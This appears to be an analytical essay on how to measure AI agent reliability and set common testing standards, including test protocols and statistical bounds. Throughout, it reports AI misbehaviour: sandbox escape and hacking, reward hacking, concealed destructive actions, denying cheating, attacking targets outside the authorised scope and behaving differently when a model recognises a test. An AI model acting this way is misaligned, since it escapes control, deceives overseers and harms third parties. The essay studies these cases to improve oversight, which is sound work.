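An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, in which the agent serves simulated airline customers. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

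Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but some did much worse when the instructions were reworded. Newer models' stated confidence was more accurate overall, but on GAIA it distinguished their successes from their failures no better than before. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

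Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores online. In late November the newest models it covered included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. It had no results for later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the finding may be out of date for the strongest agents.

### Weaknesses in the metrics

Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges exaggerate how far reliability lags behind accuracy. Eight of the agents, including the least accurate, had a perfect score for coping with failing tools and could not improve on it. It is fairer to compare how far agents fall short of a perfect score. The most accurate agent makes 76% fewer errors than the least accurate one, and its reliability score falls short of 1 by 52% less, so reliability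 still lags, but by a smaller margin.

The score also depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues intended to separate the two. An agent that can estimate its average success rate but cannot predict which tasks it will fail gets a Brier score of 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time. Rising accuracy alone should therefore have raised the reliability score, which makes the small gains on GAIA more striking.

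An agent can also get a good consistency score by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on the tracker has the fifth-highest score for consistent outcomes. Buyers therefore need to see consistency and accuracy together.

The researchers answer two other objections. The first is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway, so reliability doesn't need a separate measure. They accept this for a model that never makes mistakes, but current agents are far from that. The second is that consistency can be undesirable, for example in a brainstorming tool. They reply that users can leave out or reweight metrics to suit the job. That is sensible for a single buyer, but a developer could choose weights that favour its own model.

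The benchmarks had faults too. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. An agent that solved all 26 could still fail on up to 11% of similar tasks, at 95% confidence. In GAIA, agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and many went directly to websites that hosted the answers. The team blocked access to the file and the websites.

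An early version of the paper also had a mistake in its consistency formula, which gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. An agent that succeeded four times out of five scored zero instead of 0.36. Because the formula was public, four readers were able to find the mistake independently, and the researchers corrected it.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have run joint tests to try to agree on how to test models. Their network held joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, and published the results of a third in July 2025. It has since changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

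The February exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Korean, so an institute that tests only in English could miss the problem.

The network's third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's AISI led the work on cybersecurity. AISI lists participants from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission. Neither the United States nor China took part, although most of the leading developers are in those two countries. CAISI, the US centre, has worked with AISI separately.

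The institutes wanted to improve the tests and develop common best practices more than to rank models. Running the same test in several places can show how much a score depends on the testers. The choice of instructions alone can change a score, as it did in CAISI's mathematics tests of GLM-5.2.

Only three members ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Three teams can discover that their methods give different results, but they cannot measure well how much the results vary. If they scored the same model at 60%, 65% and 70%, the standard deviation would be five points. Assuming scores from different teams follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would be about 2.6 to 31 points.

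Smaller groups have continued the work. In January 2026, the Korean and Singaporean institutes reported on a joint test of whether agents could complete everyday office and customer service tasks without leaking private data (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). They checked both whether the agent did the job correctly and whether it leaked anything. A test that counted only leaks would give a perfect score to an agent that refused every request.

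The members have agreed to work towards shared methods, but the exercises did not set a maximum failure rate or require any developer to take a test. The exercises are most useful for finding out which details a future test protocol would have to specify.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Testing a finished model may be too late to catch some problems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation (InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026)). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. The argument is sound, although Apollo,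 which tests models for deception, had an interest in making it because it hoped to work inside AI companies.

That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish all its safety evidence because some would help competitors or malicious users. It wanted evaluators to see that evidence and report their conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools on much the same terms as its own risk team.

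METR published its first results on 5 November, covering how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not how often they failed. It estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or three times as fast would not be surprising. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews.

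Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove any information that is not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

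After reading the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

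*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued in September that METR could not do this job. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also wrote that METR was too small and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR's public disagreement with the risk report is some evidence of independence, but it does not answer the point about authority, because METR is there by invitation and lacks the legal powers of a bank examiner.

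In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. On 16 November the company announced narrower agreements with four organisations. METR will examine misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training. Apollo Research will look for attempts by models to subvert their developers' controls, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

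The terms for METR at Anthropic differ considerably from those that Apollo and Transluce have described at OpenAI:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments, with broad internal access | Four questions about subversion, with selected models and records | OpenAI's alignment tests, with a handful of models |
| Time | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
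| Company's control over reports | Can redact non-public information | Can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions and bars results on unreleased models |
| Evaluator's right to explain limits | Can disclose redactions and their effect on its findings | Can explain how redactions limit its conclusions | Can report refused access and restrictions that affected its conclusions |

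Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce cannot publish results about unreleased models, which is a serious limitation because evaluators wanted inside access partly to find problems before release. It will, however, give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also describe its working conditions according to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make them easier to compare with other evaluators'.

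Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it can publish what employees say, unless it can establish the facts independently. This could prevent misunderstandings, but it lets the company withhold awkward statements. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, and METR took none from Anthropic for its first assessment, though both AI companies supplied free computing. An evaluator may still want to stay on good terms with the company to be invited back, and Transluce is already discussing a larger assessment for early 2027. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers and compares the arrangement to contract work. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the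 agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

More access also does not make a result repeatable, because another team would need similar access to repeat METR's analysis. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating agents

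Outsiders can also compare models without the developers' help. On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's own safety tests. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking.

Gray Swan counts a run as a failure if the agent tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

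The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant, and averaged the results across scenarios. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The published rates include:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
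| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences mean much less. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%, so a single scenario could account for most of the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's models. The results for the two Google models also show that an agent's developer is a poor guide to how it behaves.

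A developer could reasonably dispute the definition, because a single percentage combines failures that call for different remedies. An agent that deletes another team's file may have misjudged whether anyone needed it, whereas one that alters its own score has clearly cheated.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes an earlier British test, in which AISI gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. This is compatible with a low rate of cheating, since a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has about a 91% chance of cheating at least once in 300 independent runs. The denials matter more for users, because they suggest that a company cannot rely on asking its agents whether they cheated and has to check the logs.

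Cheating on minor tasks may also predict worse behavior. In August, according to InternetUA, Anthropic's researchers found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But a low cheating rate in tests does not prove that a model is trustworthy. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of Gray Swan's runs might cheat more often when it thinks it is not being tested.

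Gray Swan sells security for AI systems, so alarming results could bring it business. It also has a reason not to offend developers, who are potential customers. It says it publishes every result, which makes it harder to report only favourable ones. But it writes and runs the tests itself and keeps the tasks private, so outsiders cannot check whether an agent it marked as cheating actually cheated. None of the developers appears to have published a detailed reply in the first days after the launch.

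### Laws that require audits but not a particular test

The companies can end their arrangements with METR and the other evaluators, but some states are beginning to require outside scrutiny. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

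Illinois requires an audit without prescribing a test that every model must pass. This avoids writing a bad test into law. If legislators had chosen GAIA in 2025, they would have chosen a benchmark whose answers agents could look up. Tests also go out of date quickly as models improve.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that talk of auditing AI companies was premature because the companies did not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra thought outside auditors could be valuable, but wanted companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers could develop standards.

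Without such standards, an audit could reward a vague promise. Suppose one developer promises that its agents will cheat in fewer than 1% of runs, and an auditor finds that they cheat in 2%. Another developer promises only to monitor cheating and does so, but its agents cheat in half of their runs. If the auditors check only whether each developer kept its promise, the first fails and the second passes.

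## What the disputes have in common and what a common standard would need

The seven disputes concern very different machines, but the parties repeatedly lacked the same three things: an agreed definition of failure, a test both sides thought fair, and access for outsiders.

| Dispute | Claim | What was missing | Who held the data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M85 bomblets | Manufacturers and governments: fewer than 1% or 2% become duds | Failure definition, realistic test, some access | Manufacturers and armies held test data, clearance teams held field data | The 2008 treaty set design rules instead of a failure rate |
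| Patriot | US Army: 96% success, later 59% | Failure definition, access | The US Army and Israel, though crews recorded little | No settlement; the Pentagon declined a joint study |
| Soviet nuclear tests | US government: likely breaches of the 150-kiloton limit | Calibrated test, access | The Soviet Union | Joint measurements in 1988, new protocol in 1990 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing: a false MCAS activation is no worse than a "major" failure | Realistic test, access | Boeing | Two crashes, a redesign and separate reviews by foreign regulators |
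| Driverless cars | Waymo and Tesla: fewer crashes than human drivers | Failure definition, agreed baseline, access at Tesla | The companies | Strong evidence for Waymo on injuries; Tesla's claims remain open |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek: three to six months behind the leaders. CAISI: about eight | Agreed test, some access | DeepSeek published the weights, CAISI kept some tests private | No settlement |
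| Claude in the military | Anthropic: too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Pentagon: might stop working in an operation | All three | Anthropic knew the training, the Pentagon knew the use | Opposite court rulings; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In every case, outsiders lacked some of the access they needed. Usually the party making the claim also held the records that could have refuted it. The exception was the Soviet tests, where the Americans made the claim and the Soviets knew the yields.

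Access alone would not have settled these disputes. Some of the relevant Patriot data was never recorded, so opening the Army's files would not supply it. Anyone can download DeepSeek V4, but people still disagree about which tests should count. The Pentagon could run Claude on any prompts it chose, but it gave the court no results.

Definitions caused the least trouble when the parties were measuring a physical quantity, such as explosive yield in kilotons, or when regulators had written the definitions years earlier, as in aviation. Even with those definitions, Boeing could misclassify a failure.

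Only the nuclear dispute ended with a shared measurement, and by then both governments wanted an agreement for other reasons. A standard of evidence cannot make hostile parties settle, but it could narrow what they argue about.

### Fixing the claim before the test

The Army could move Patriot's success rate from 96% to 59% by rescoring the same engagements. AI developers can also change a failure rate by changing what counts as a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company replayed 54,218 of its employees' past programming tasks with the new model and had another model flag misbehaviour and grade its severity. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags, a rate of 0.06%, for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It received milder flags, such as for overstating its success, on 13.6% of the tasks. Whether the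 model "fails in under 1% of runs" therefore depends on which flags count as failures, so the parties need to define failure before they see the results.

A claim also needs stated operating conditions, and someone has to check them against field data. Norway and many other countries bought the newer cluster munitions because manufacturers' tests showed failure rates as low as 1%, according to Norwegian People's Aid. By the time evidence from Lebanon cast doubt on those rates, Norway had 53,000 cluster shells, which King and colleagues put at 40% of its artillery ammunition.

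A sentence in the instructions can affect an AI agent's behaviour as much as the ground affects whether a bomblet explodes. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, says the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, compared with 48% for its predecessor. The UK's AISI tried the same model in a different simulation, a hard hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that a zero in its own test does not show that the model will respect every boundary. A buyer would need to know which kind of instructions its staff write.

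### Counting failures and uses

The Patriot crews did not routinely attach recorders, and federal crash reports for driverless cars do not include mileage. In both cases, outsiders could argue about individual events but could not calculate a dependable rate of success or failure. A common standard would have to require logs and records of how much each system was used, including runs that someone stopped early.

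A common standard would also have to define a trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines tests in which AI developers reported zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity. These counts can't be compared as if they were the same kind of trial. A reported 0% with no denominator may not mean that there were no failures, because 0.4% also rounds to zero.

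Tesla's 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" show why a standard should require an upper bound on the failure rate, which is easy to report, as well as a count of failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) studies how often AI models get simple mathematics problems wrong, using up to a million runs. Where a model made no mistakes, the paper gives the failure rate as between 0 and 0.00053% rather than as zero. An army could never fire a million bomblets to check a claim, but software testers can sometimes run that many trials, at least for tasks that take seconds.

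### Scoring, access and retesting

Americans and Soviets could trust each other's instruments more after both had measured the same explosions. AI testers can do something similar by running a reference model whose results everyone knows. Such checks matter even when nobody is cheating, because testers also make mistakes. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test nineteen days after publishing the system card because it had set up the evaluation wrongly.

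Testers also need to calibrate the scoring by mixing in logs with known failures. If the scorers catch 90% of these, an agent that fails 1% of the time will appear to fail only 0.9% of the time, so the tester needs 332 clean runs instead of 299 to support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%.

The Army and Raytheon did most of the official scoring of Patriot, and both wanted it to look good. The choice of scorer matters for AI too (METR, 2026). When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. A scorer can count that as a success, a failure or an invalid run. METR is independent of OpenAI, but OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the published summary. A neutral scorer also needs the right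 to publish its results without the developer's approval.

Scorers also need to check what an agent did against what it said it did. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in which an automatic grader flagged the model for cheating several times. At first, peralice took several of these flags for grader errors because the model's account looked honest, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its code.

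Boeing's unshared simulator result shows the risk of letting developers decide how much access to give. But developers have real secrets, and the American CORRTEX recorder is a useful precedent because its designers made it capture a bomb's yield without capturing its design. An AI tester could similarly run private tasks on the developer's servers and take away the agent's actions and outputs but not its weights. The tasks would stay private if the developer could not read the server's logs. Questions about how a model came to behave as it does require more access, which is why some evaluators now work inside the companies.

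Finally, Boeing let MCAS move the tail four times as far as before and kept the old classification. AI developers change their products much faster. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers an assessment that lasted less than three weeks. An early variant with some safeguards switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the same test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Testing clearly improved the model, but the perfect score is weak evidence about other dangerous requests, because OpenAI knew which weakness SecureBio had found. A standard should therefore require new test questions after a repair.

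### Safety cases

Even a good test measures only one thing about a system. A safety case is a written argument, based on tests and other evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies.

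Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent to decide 1,000 refund requests a day. The top claim is that the agent's mistakes will cost the retailer no more than £2,000 a day on average. A test supports the claim that the agent fails in under 1% of runs, or fewer than ten requests a day. The payment system supports a second claim, that no refund can exceed £200. Together, these claims support the top claim, provided that the requests in the test resemble real ones and that each failure affects only one refund. Writing out the argument exposes those two assumptions, so critics can challenge them directly. It also shows that the argument does not cover leaks of customers' data, which would need separate evidence.

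Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on safety cases for AI because it concentrates on the moment of release. They think this work treats a model as safe because the developer could not find a problem in it. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not just because they pass tests. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to base a safety case on their choices in training, the safeguards at release and the monitoring afterwards, and to keep revising it until they retire the model.

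This is good advice, but evidence from development will probably carry less weight for AI than for engines. Engineers can explain why a rounded window resists cracks, but nobody can yet explain in the same way why a training method should prevent deception. Monitoring after release is easier to justify. Anthropic, for example, raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

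Other critics doubt the whole approach. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one compelling argument before "testing can stop". Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", meaning a document that exists to approve a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout a system's life, and that Bowen and colleagues misread British defence practice.

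The reply defends safety cases that are done well, but the critics worry about what a company will write when it wants to release a product. One proposed remedy is for reviewers to also read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues note that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. Even without a document called a risk case, someone outside the company needs access to the evidence and enough time to argue that the system is dangerous.

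Feakins and colleagues also warn against turning safety cases into fixed rules, because the argument should suit the system and its use. A common standard could allow for this by specifying how to run and report tests while letting developers build different arguments on the results.

### A protocol for an agent that fails in under 1% of runs

The retailer's test might follow these rules, which the developer, the retailer and an outside tester sign before the first run:

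| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | This version of the agent, with these instructions and tools, fails in under 1% of refund requests |
| Failure | It pays the wrong amount, breaks a written policy, reveals another customer's data, wrongly refuses a refund, misreports what it did or does not finish |
| Tasks | The tester picks 775 different requests at random from the past month, after the developer has frozen the version |
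| Result | The agent passes with three failures or fewer |
| Scoring | Two outside scorers read the full logs, with known failures mixed in |
| Records | The tester publishes every count, including interrupted runs |
| Expiry | The result lapses when anyone changes the model, instructions or tools, or after six months |

The tester could instead have chosen about 300 runs with no failures. Both plans give a 95% upper bound of 1% (the exact numbers are 299 and 773), so an agent that really fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing either. The longer test is much fairer to good agents:

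| True failure rate | Chance of passing 299 runs with no failures | Chance of passing 773 runs with at most three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 46% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% |

The parties must choose the test plan in advance. Suppose the developer may stop after 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two, or 773 with three. Each stopping point is valid on its own, but together they give an agent with a 1% failure rate about an 11% chance of passing.

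Using different requests matters because repeated runs of the same request give correlated results. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of how agents handle faulty tools, repeats the same 24 tasks with different models and faults, so its conclusions rest on an analysis that groups results by task.

Most cases fall between full independence and exact repetition. If a tester runs each task m times and the results for a task have a correlation of ρ, n runs are worth roughly

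n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 300 runs made up of 60 requests with five runs each. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth 300/3, or 100 runs, and a perfect result gives a bound of 3% instead of 1%.

Repeated runs help test a different claim, that the agent will never do something terrible when given one particular request. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports safety failures in about 5.5% of runs even at the setting that makes a model's answers least random. At that rate, a tester who tries a prompt three times has an 84% chance of seeing no failure. For the most dangerous requests, the retailer would need a separate series of repeated runs.

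Suppose the developer updates the model after 500 of the 775 runs. Even if the remaining 275 are perfect, they give an upper bound of 1.1% on the new version's failure rate, so the agent has not passed. The protocol requires the test to start again with new requests, even if the developer argues that the change was trivial and the earlier runs should count. The developer may be right, but it also has the most to gain from making that argument.

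Every month after release, the tester would score a random sample of the agent's real work. If 1% of the test runs failed but 5% of the real ones did, the test requests were not representative, and the field data should take precedence over the test results.

### A threshold can make harm look acceptable

An agent that runs a million times a day with a 1% failure rate fails 10,000 times a day. Certifying that it meets the standard could make those failures seem acceptable.

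The best reply is that companies still make claims without a threshold, only vaguer ones. A standard can require them to state the expected number of failures and the likely harm alongside the failure rate, and it can specify that passing does not entitle anyone to use the system. This works for refunds, where people broadly agree on what a mistake costs, but it does not resolve the objection that a machine should never decide to kill. Legislators have to settle whether a machine may ever make that decision before anyone designs a test.

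When even the lowest rate a test could measure would be too high for the worst failure, design rules are a better fallback. The cluster munitions treaty limits the number of bomblets in each weapon. A comparable rule for an AI agent might forbid it from deleting backups or sending money without a second person's approval. An inspector can check the agent's permissions in an afternoon, but the rule works only if the second person has enough time and information to say no.

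### Developers may train for the test

Once developers have to pass a test to sell a product, they will improve whatever the test measures. This is good if the test resembles real use, because an agent that gets better at a random sample of real refund requests gets better at handling refunds. It is a problem if the test contains shortcuts or a fixed set of questions.

Testers can draw new tasks after the developer has frozen the model. OpenAI did a version of this with GPT-6 Astra, building two of its tests after training had finished. In one, the model had to accept a second model's refusal to approve an action. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round the refusal, while its predecessor did so in 5% of runs. In the other, which involved warnings such as denied access, GPT-6 Astra still looked for a way round in 19% of runs, so new tests can evidently still find faults. But OpenAI wrote both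 tests itself and knew what it had been training the model to do, so an outsider's new test would be stronger evidence.

Secret test tasks eventually leak or become familiar. A standard can then rely more on field data. A developer can improve its results in the field only by making the product work better or by hiding failures, and compulsory logs and outside scorers make failures harder to hide.

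### Models may recognise that someone is testing them

An AI model, unlike a bomblet, can sometimes tell when it is being tested. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from one automated assessment. The 2026 system cards describe a larger problem.

Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. The usual calculation gives an upper bound on the true rate of about 0.26%, well within a 1% limit. But across Apollo's tests, the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2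 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests.

Anthropic looks for signs that a model recognizes it is being tested, both inside the model and in its words. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Cheema complains that the card does not estimate whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

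The effect can be large. In an experiment they call very tentative, peralice added one line to a task telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) also cites causal evidence from inside the companies, in work by OpenAI and Apollo where suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour.

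When a model recognises that it is being tested, the test can overstate the danger as well as understate it. AISI pointed out that GPT-6 Astra might have attacked outside targets only because it had correctly worked out that they were simulated. A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that all six models it studies represent test prompts and real prompts differently internally. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reports that detecting a test and behaving differently in it can diverge substantially. High recognition rates are therefore a reason to measure how recognition affects behaviour, but they do not justify discarding every result.

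Suppose the refund agent recognises 40% of the 775 runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 465 runs are then evidence of how it behaves in real work, and three failures among them give an upper bound of 1.7% on the failure rate. The true rate could be higher than that if the agent is best at recognising tests in the situations where it would otherwise misbehave.

Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more like real work. When OpenAI replayed its employees' tasks, GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, far less than in Apollo's scenarios. It had 53% fewer serious flags than its predecessor overall, and about 57% fewer when tasks in which either model voiced suspicion were left out. That small difference is reassuring, but a model may recognise a test without saying so, and according to the same system card, GPT-6 Astra is better than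 its predecessor at controlling what it reveals in its reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures how easily models detect a particular test, so testers could at least discard the most obvious ones.

The monthly audit of real work is a stronger safeguard because it involves no test for the agent to detect. The agent may behave better because people read its logs, but the result remains valid as long as they keep reading them, since the audit is then part of the operating conditions. Audits come too late for failures that must not happen even once, so the fallback for those is again to limit what the agent can do.

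### Rivals may refuse access

Two nuclear powers agreed to admit each other's scientists because the access was mutual. Large AI companies could make a similar deal because each has models to test and secrets to protect. Such a deal would be harder between countries. DeepSeek already publishes its weights, so American companies would gain little by opening their own models in return.

If a developer still refuses, the parties can at least state who has the burden of proof. In 775 independent runs, 3 or fewer failures show at 95% confidence that the refund agent's failure rate is below 1%, and 14 or more show that it is above 1%. A result of 4 to 13 failures shows neither. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would give an undecided result about 54% of the time, so the rule on who has the burden of proof will often determine the outcome. The same rule can apply when a developer allows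 no test.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense when it holds the data and other people bear the risk. It also gives a developer with a good product a reason to share its data. But a refusal to share is not evidence that the product fails, just as the American government's inability to verify Soviet tests was not evidence of cheating. As in Anthropic's case, uncertainty may justify a customer in choosing another supplier, but a government that wants to penalise a company should have to produce evidence.
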